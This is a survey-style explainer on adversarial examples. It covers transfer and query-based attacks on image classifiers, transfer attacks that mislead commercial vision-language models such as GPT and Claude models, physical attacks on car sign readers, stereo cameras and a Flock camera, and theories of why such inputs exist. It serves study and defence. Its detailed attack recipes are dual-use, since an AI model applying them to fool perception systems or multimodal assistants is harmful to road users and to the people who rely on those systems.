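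The attacker can also use several surrogates at once, since a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Liu and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of four classifiers and attacked the average. A fifth classifier got at most 6% of the altered photographs right, even though the changes were smaller than before. Dong and colleagues found that averaging the raw scores instead worked better.

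### Why a chosen label transfers less well

Liu and colleagues tried to make models give a particular wrong label. Examples made on one surrogate succeeded on another model at most 4% of the time, while examples made on four surrogates succeeded on a fifth model 11% to 46% of the time.

To see why, they took a photograph and mapped the label each model gave to images in a two-dimensional slice around it. The region given the true label had nearly the same boundary in every model, so a change that moved the image out of this region in one model usually did so in the others. Farther out, the models disagreed about the labels. No model used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the slice. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the shared region, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region for a chosen label, which may be small or in a different place in the target model.

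Some of the difficulty came from stopping attacks too early. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study that attributed the problem to earlier tests allowing only a few steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested an attack that directly raises the chosen label's raw score. For the most favourable pair of models, its success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300, but for the least favourable pair it was only 1.3% after 300 steps.

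Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier with an unknown model and a different list of labels. Of the targeted examples made on four surrogates, 76% received labels irrelevant to the picture, but only 18% received labels close to the target label. The researchers judged the labels by eye.

### A common test for transfer attacks

Dong's and Xie's teams reported different results for iterative FGSM on the same two models because they used different images and settings. This makes it hard to tell from separate papers which attack is better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. They sorted the attacks into six categories by what each one changes:

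- how the attack uses gradients, as with momentum
- the input, as with resizing
- the quantity that the attack maximises, often a difference in the surrogate's internal features
- the surrogate's own structure or training
- the number of surrogates
- the way the attack produces perturbations, with a trained generator network in place of a separate search for each image

The test used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The usual surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. The targets included other convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another) and five defended systems. The table gives untargeted success rates, and its last column excludes ResNet-50, which Wang and colleagues include in their averages.

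| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Mean of 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| With momentum and resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| OPS, the best input-varying attack | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

Using more surrogates also raised the success rate. Momentum attacks crafted on ResNet-50 alone had an average success rate of 27.7% against the nine targets outside a group of four convolutional networks, while attacks crafted on all four networks averaged 52.2% against the same targets.

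One of the defended models, trained on adversarial examples, misclassified about 40% of the images under even the weakest attacks. The success rate counts every wrong answer, so much of that 40% is probably images it would have misclassified anyway. Nearly all targeted attacks on it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient methods did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, and attributed this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Some papers had also compared input-varying attacks with gradient methods, which are generally weaker, instead of with other input-varying attacks. Others had tested images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store. A weakness of the benchmark is that it fixes the number of steps but not the computation per step. Many of the best attacks average gradients over several copies of the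 image at each step, so they use far more computation than plain iterative FGSM.

Wang and colleagues write that input-varying attacks designed for chosen labels generally beat adapted untargeted ones, and they call Everywhere, an attack of the first kind, the state of the art. But in their own results, Everywhere averages 41.3%, while L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, averages 56.6%.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

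If the target returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient instead of computing it on a surrogate. The simplest method, finite differences, raises one pixel value by a small amount h, divides the change in loss by h, and repeats this for every pixel value. This takes one query for the original image and one for each pixel value, which is 785 queries for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit and 150,529 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A 20-step attack on the photograph needs about three million queries, which would cost about $3,000 at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000.

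Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels together instead. Their method draws m random patterns u₁, …, uₘ, adds and subtracts a small multiple σ of each, and weights each pattern by the difference it makes:

estimated gradient = (1 / 2σm) · Σ [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)] · uₖ

This takes 2m queries, where the attacker chooses m. The estimate is rough, but the attack can still succeed. In the earlier linear example, with 150,528 weights of size 0.001, changing each value by 16/255 raises the score by 9.4 if every sign is right. If only 55% of the signs are right, the helpful changes outnumber the harmful ones by 10% of the total, and the score still rises by 0.94. Reaching 55% takes about 2,400 random patterns, or 4,800 queries. Using the same 4,800 queries to test single pixels would reveal only 3%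 of the signs and raise the score by 0.30.

Ilyas and colleagues used their approach against Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service that Google had trained on its own data. The Google service in Papernot's experiment was a different product, which customers trained themselves.

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel in that square up or down to the limit of the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search continues. A single query can test a 56 × 56 square, which contains 9,408 values. Changing whole squares works well against image classifiers because they tend to react more to a uniform patch than to the same amount of change scattered at random.

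### When the target returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the model's labels cannot tell which small changes to an ordinary photograph bring it closer to being misclassified, because the label usually stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already labels differently, such as a picture of something else, and move it towards the photograph the attacker wants to disguise. The attacker can find the decision boundary, where the label changes, by repeatedly halving the interval between the two images, and ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the original distance.

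The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, takes a random walk along the boundary between images the model labels correctly and images it labels wrongly. It tries a small sideways step and a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Many of these attempts fail and give the attacker little information. HopSkipJump, a 2019 method by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, makes better use of the model's labels. It tries many small random changes around a point on the boundary, adds up those that keep the label wrong, and subtracts those that restore the right one. The result points roughly away from the correctly labelled region. The attack steps in that direction, searches back towards the original photograph for a closer boundary point, and repeats.

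Each answer reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on, so these attacks generally need more queries than attacks that use scores, often thousands for one photograph. A service can notice or limit that many queries, and the number needed is an even greater obstacle when every query is an attempted fraud.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Companies charge for each reply from a commercial vision-language model, and most published attacks on such models rely on transfer. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose surrogates were three versions of CLIP, an openly released model trained to match pictures with captions. At each of 300 steps, the attack randomly cropped the source image, enlarged the crop to full size, and adjusted the pixels to bring the crop's embedding closer to that of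 an unrelated target image.

To score the attack, they asked the commercial model to caption both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated how similar the captions were, and any rating above 0.3 counted as success. They also gave each target image several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered image. The table shows results for 100 images with a budget of 16/255.

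| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The attack usually conveyed some of the target image but rarely the whole scene. It also needed fairly large pixel changes. When these were limited to 4/255, success fell to 26% on GPT-4o, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 29% to 1%. The reasoning model o1 resisted the attack no better than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because o1 reasons in text after a similar vision component has already misread the picture.

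Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested Li's method on newer models, using 1,000 image pairs, five surrogates and a required similarity of at least 0.5. The method succeeded 28.5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. These rates can't be compared directly with the 95% from 2025 because the threshold is stricter. But Claude was the more resistant of the two families in the earlier tests and the less resistant in these, which suggests that its advantage was not lasting. Claude may have resisted the earlier attacks because its image encoder bore little resemblance to the surrogates. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also explains weak transfer to commercial models by a larger gap between surrogate and target.

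Overfitting to the surrogate is a problem here too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes this to earlier methods matching only the surrogate's final layer. Jia and colleagues' own attack matches groups of image patches as well as the overall embedding, and randomly varies brightness and colour balance as it runs. It succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8, and 75.0% on average across six commercial models. But they chose some of the attack's settings by testing on the same six models, which an attacker relying purely on transfer could not do.

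Their August 2026 test on five other models is therefore better evidence. The attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain these rates, because in the earlier test on six models the weakest attack scored about 0.1% under the same rule.

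## Do these attacks work on real objects seen by real cameras?

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the model an image file. But a car or surveillance camera takes its own pictures, and the research organisation RAND notes that an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. The attacker therefore has to alter a physical object, and the alteration must still fool the model when a camera photographs it.

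A printed attack pattern can change in many ways before it reaches the classifier. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and their colours vary from one print to the next. Sun and shadow change how bright the surface looks. The attacker doesn't know how far away the camera will be or at what angle, and from a distance a detailed pattern covers only a few pixels. The camera adds noise, and its software may then resize and compress the picture.

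In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues showed that adversarial images printed on paper could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone held nearly parallel to the page. Other researchers soon found that small changes in viewpoint often stopped the images from fooling the classifier, which suggested that real systems might be safe.

### Optimising over many conditions at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by simulating the conditions during the attack. They called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be one random set of conditions, such as "turn the object 20 degrees, move the camera back, dim the light", and let t(x) be the picture that results from an object with surface pattern x. The attacker looks for an altered pattern x′ that does best on average:

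maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The first term rewards patterns that make the model give the chosen wrong label. The second penalises visible change, and λ sets how heavily. LAB codes colours so that equal distances between them look roughly equally different to people.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability favours patterns that never fail badly. If one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives 0.60 from both, the average logarithm is (−0.01 − 4.61) / 2 = −2.31 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the attack selects the second.

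No one can compute the average over every possible condition, so the attack estimates it from a sample. At each step of projected gradient descent, Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 simulated views, at least eight of which were new. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the simulated photograph is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. The attack can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the surface pattern.

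The best-known example in "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 label it "rifle", a target chosen at random. To design the pattern, the researchers simulated different poses, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They then took 100 photographs of the printed turtle from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82% of the photographs "rifle", 2% "turtle" and 16% something else. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, it labelled 59% "espresso" and 10% correctly. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

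These were white-box attacks on a classifier that only had to name the main object in a photograph. The printed results come from only two objects. In simulation, 200 pairings of an object with a target label averaged 83.4% success, but some did far worse. Athalye and colleagues found that working under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, which is easier to see.

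### Glasses, stickers and a patch

A year earlier, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used a simpler form of averaging against face recognition. They optimised a pattern for spectacle frames over several photographs of the wearer, penalised colours their printer could not produce, and stuck the printed pattern to real frames. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. The networks, which the researchers had trained, failed to recognise the wearers in at least 80% of the images. Impersonation was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images, but two of the other attempts succeeded only about 16% of the time.

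In outdoor tests published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a road-sign classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in every photograph from the stationary tests, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a moving car. Again the attackers knew the model, and the model classified signs that had already been cropped out of the scene.

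The adversarial patch, which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not have to be made for a particular object. They set no limit on how much the pixels within a small area could change, and optimised the pattern over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. The result was a garish sticker that anyone could print and place next to an object. On a table with a banana, it changed a classifier's answer from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. This was a demonstration on one scene, and the success rates in the paper came from pasting patches into images digitally.

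### Beyond printed patterns

Researchers have since attacked vehicle cameras with light, shadow and the road itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews many of these attacks. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier misclassified the sign as 80 km/h. Another, GhostStripe, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker affects only some rows and leaves coloured stripes across the sign in the image. Retroreflective patches have no effect by day but disrupt sign recognition at night, when the car's headlights illuminate them.

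Other attacks don't alter signs. Patterns that resemble dirt on the road have made lane-centring systems steer to one side, and electronic displays have shown cars fake pedestrians. Adding a laser scanner (LiDAR) doesn't necessarily help, because Gupta and Passerone also describe an attack that spoofs the scanner so that its readings are consistent with the camera's picture. The evidence for these attacks varies a good deal. One team, for example, tested its vehicle camouflage on a scale model and in a driving simulator.

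### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their models secret, unlike most academic researchers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore tried sticker attacks on four 2023 and 2024 cars from leading US brands. They chose the three published attacks that had hidden a physical sign from a model other than the one used to make the stickers (the surrogate). Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one recognising both. Using two surrogates per attack gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, and they tested each three times.

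| Attack | Success on its surrogate, original paper | Success on its surrogate, as rebuilt | Transfer, original paper | Stop signs hidden from cars | Speed signs hidden from cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt's team) | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 4 combinations | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 4 combinations | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 4 combinations | 0 of 6 |

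Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. FTE, which had transferred best between academic models and had also fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on every car. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the failures, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on their surrogate models.

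Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 0.9 probability of success at each, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since one success is enough. With a probability of only 0.1 at each moment, the false sign registers 65% of the time. Successive video frames are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less once they accounted for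 memory, even when the attacker had white-box access.

Memory of signs cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that failed to detect a stop sign did have a memory. Many of the other failures probably happened because the attacks did not transfer to the models in the cars.

The tests took place on a rooftop car park in bright sun at 5 mph. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its camera had unusually many chances to recognise the sign despite the stickers. Attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but they count every car the brands sold, which assumes that one model represents a brand's whole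 range.

### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Some physical attacks exploit ambiguity in how a system measures distance, rather than a neural network's learned quirks. A stereo system uses two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. Nearer objects shift more. With typical values (lenses with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 12 cm apart), the distance in metres is 120 divided by the shift in pixels, so the back of a car 6 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 24 and 16 match just as well, and the system may place the car at 5 or 7.5 metres instead.

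The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was. According to the university, the error was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested its work in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The September announcement gives no success rates, distances or speeds, and it mentions collisions only as possibilities.

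It also states that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. Other results suggest that this depends on the pattern. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating a pattern within a patch barely affected a stereo model, which put the patch at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, and that patches needed a more carefully designed structure. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) also obtained wrong depths from stereo models, using optimised patterns. Rampazzi's more worrying point may be that a striped fence can cause the same error by accident, without any attacker. Her team's defences therefore change how the system handles repeated patterns, instead of training it on more examples of them.

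### The car and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and record passing vehicles, and many US police forces use them. In August 2026 the security professional Bill Swearingen announced at the Def Con hacking conference that a computer-generated pattern had defeated a Flock camera. He and the video channel Donut Media had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and driven it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said that after about 31 million tests, his system had produced patterns that beat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Those tests were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). His project, noRecognition, is also a crowdfunded clothing brand.

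The pattern worked less well on the road. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), which covered Donut Media's video in September, reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only above 75%. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

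The team got one car past one camera, but with its windows covered, nobody could safely drive it. The result is also weak evidence that the pattern itself fooled the detector, whose confidence might also drop for a car with its windows hidden under any wrap. Neither outlet mentions a comparison with a car covered, windows included, in plain vinyl or a random print.

### Why not just remove the sign?

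Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could take it down or put a bag over it. They added that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind and vandals remove them. The commercial tests strengthen their case. Removing a sign works at every distance and against every make of car, while stickers have to keep working throughout the approach against a model the attacker has never seen. RAND similarly complains that work on novel attacks neglects whether they are feasible and practical.

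One reply is that people notice a missing sign and replace it, but a sign that only machines misread could stay up for weeks and endanger only automated cars. This is a fair point about flickering LEDs or patches that work only under headlights. It is less convincing for large black and white stickers, which passers-by can see, though they might take them for graffiti.

Removal also can't make a car detect something false, such as a pedestrian on an empty road or a limit of 80 on a 30 sign. An attacker could put up a counterfeit 80 sign, but human drivers would see it too. Attacks that make a car detect false signs or objects are therefore more concerning than attacks that hide real ones, and a car's memory for signs also makes false detections easier to cause.

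The objection is weakest when the camera is looking for the attacker. A driver can take off a number plate, but that is illegal and easy for a police officer to spot. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) therefore designed an adversarial rim for the plate that is meant to be legal on the road, and asked whether an attacker with few resources could make it work. Their attack was white-box, against an open-source plate reader, so a driver trying to evade a commercial camera would still need the pattern to transfer to that camera's plate reader.

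## Why do such inputs exist at all?

Spam filters, digit classifiers, ImageNet networks and vision-language models all make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, so the cause is probably not a flaw in any one design. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. Several are compatible with each other, but none accounts for every experimental result.

Szegedy and colleagues offered little more than an analogy with the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational, so a classifier that failed only on rational numbers would pass any random test. But every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny change to any input could make this classifier fail. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the analogy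 doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

### Small changes to a nearly linear model

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* instead attributed such inputs to networks behaving almost linearly. Network designers favour components that behave this way because they are easier to train. In a linear model, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score, as in the earlier example with 150,528 values. If deep networks are close enough to linear around an ordinary image, the same must happen in them.

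The main evidence is the success of FGSM. It takes one straight step, which would often fail if the loss curved sharply. On one CIFAR-10 network, it produced an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 96.6%. The paper also reports that radial basis function networks, a strongly non-linear type, were less vulnerable. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation no longer holds, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

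Tanay and Griffin argued that extra pixels need not make a classifier easier to attack, because they increase the ordinary score as well as the attacker's total effect, and the ratio between the two can stay the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200, about 51 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the digits fail took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, but the L2 size of the digits grows by about the same factor, and the changes were equally visible. The number of pixels is therefore not a cause in itself. The test is less decisive about photographs, because neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are nearly identical, while a larger photograph can contain new detail.

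They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples, and something else must lead a classifier to put weight on directions that people ignore.

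Tanay and Griffin attribute such inputs to a tilted decision boundary. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes where the boundary cuts through this sheet but hardly constrains the angle of the cut. A boundary almost parallel to the sheet can still separate the classes, but every image is then close to it, in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

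Suppose that images have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another, and that the classifier's boundary tilts from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, only 0.2% of images change label. But for an image one unit from the centre along the first direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 units to 0.16. A change about one-sixth as large is now enough to fool the classifier, even though it has lost almost no accuracy.

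Tanay and Griffin found that the strongest tilt in linear classifiers came from overfitting, and that proper regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights) avoided it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks. However, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models, which are usual remedies for overfitting, did not significantly reduce deep networks' vulnerability. This suggests that overfitting alone does not explain the tilt in those networks.

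### Errors close to everything

Another argument depends only on how often a classifier errs, regardless of how it learned. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on an artificial task, which was to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space a point was on. The spheres had radius 1 and 1.3, and the points were spread evenly over them. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

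Geometry explains this. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, if they form a round cap at one pole. On an ordinary globe, the edge of such a cap is about 78 degrees above the equator. In 500 dimensions it is only about 6 degrees above, because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator. Most points are therefore near the cap. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance to an error that holds for any model and is roughly

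Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For 99% accuracy, the limit is 2.33 / √500, or about 0.10. To double this distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Almost every classifier makes some errors, so the argument turns on whether real images are as spread out as the points on these spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended it to images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and made this condition explicit. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. With at least the following probability, a random image from this class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an error:

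1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values, and it rises as they cluster. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is 99.97%, and an L2 distance of 1 is equivalent to flipping one pixel from black to white. But if every pixel of a 28 × 28 image used only half of the brightness range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, which is like changing every pixel by a third of the full range. Real digits are much more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

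Shafahi and colleagues also proved that resolution alone makes no difference. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the L2 norm of the images. Image variety matters more. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many pixel values (3,072) as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136), but classifiers were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training.

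Gilmer and colleagues' own test on MNIST shows that geometry leaves much unexplained. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

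### Patterns that predict the label but escape people

Ilyas and colleagues start from the premise that training rewards only correct labels, so a classifier will use any pattern that helps to predict them, whether or not a person would notice it. If photographs contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, accurate classifiers will rely on those patterns and attackers can exploit them. Adversarial examples would then result from patterns that the model had learned correctly.

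Formally, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A feature with an average of 0.3 is useful, but if the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label.

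Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for each training photograph. In one version the choice is random. In the other, each class has a fixed replacement, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Perturb the photograph with PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the classifier gives the new label.
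4. Store the perturbed photograph under the new label. To a person it still looks like a dog, with the wrong label.
5. Train a second classifier from scratch on these photographs alone.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second classifier would learn nothing about real frogs from them, and with random labels it should score around 10%. It scored 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with fixed replacement labels, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On nine groups of animal photographs from ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

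In the version with random labels, a perturbation can add a faint trace of a feature that people do see, and the second classifier can learn a little from it. Gabriel Goh investigated this problem. Fixed replacement labels avoid it because the visible features then point to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call them frogs. The second classifier labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly and gave 16.2% the replacement label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on fragile features. This time the second classifier labelled 5.8% correctly and gave 65.5% the replacement label.

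They also rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. After ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs, a classifier correctly labelled 48.2% of test images under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the originals. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

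Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples carry no such features. He trained ten more classifiers and changed the attack so that each step pushed the target classifier towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the right one. The attack therefore had to avoid any pattern that all the classifiers had learned, because it would fool the ten as well. He then tested the resulting examples on a new classifier that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed replacement labels. The L∞ budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 2.5.

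| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new classifier | Correct labels after relabelled training | Replacement labels after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled its target almost every time, but a classifier trained on its perturbations learned only the visible shapes. Even with ordinary PGD, the L∞ test produced more replacement labels than correct ones. Hidden patterns therefore don't always outweigh visible ones, although the original figures might suggest they do.

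Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, telling all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

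Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to rule out such cases. They claim that removing a model's bugs will not remove every adversarial example, because some come from features that help the model. The experiments support this narrower claim well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and keeps the distinction, calling the examples that don't come from such features "adversarial bugs". *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also have adversarial examples, so learned features cannot explain all of them. The proof uses the same kind of geometric argument as the one about spheres.

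### Too little data

A training set may be large enough to make a classifier accurate but too small to make it robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a simple model with two classes. The average images of the two classes are exact opposites, and every image is its class average plus random noise. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) works through the result. One example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn one that resists L∞ attacks grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

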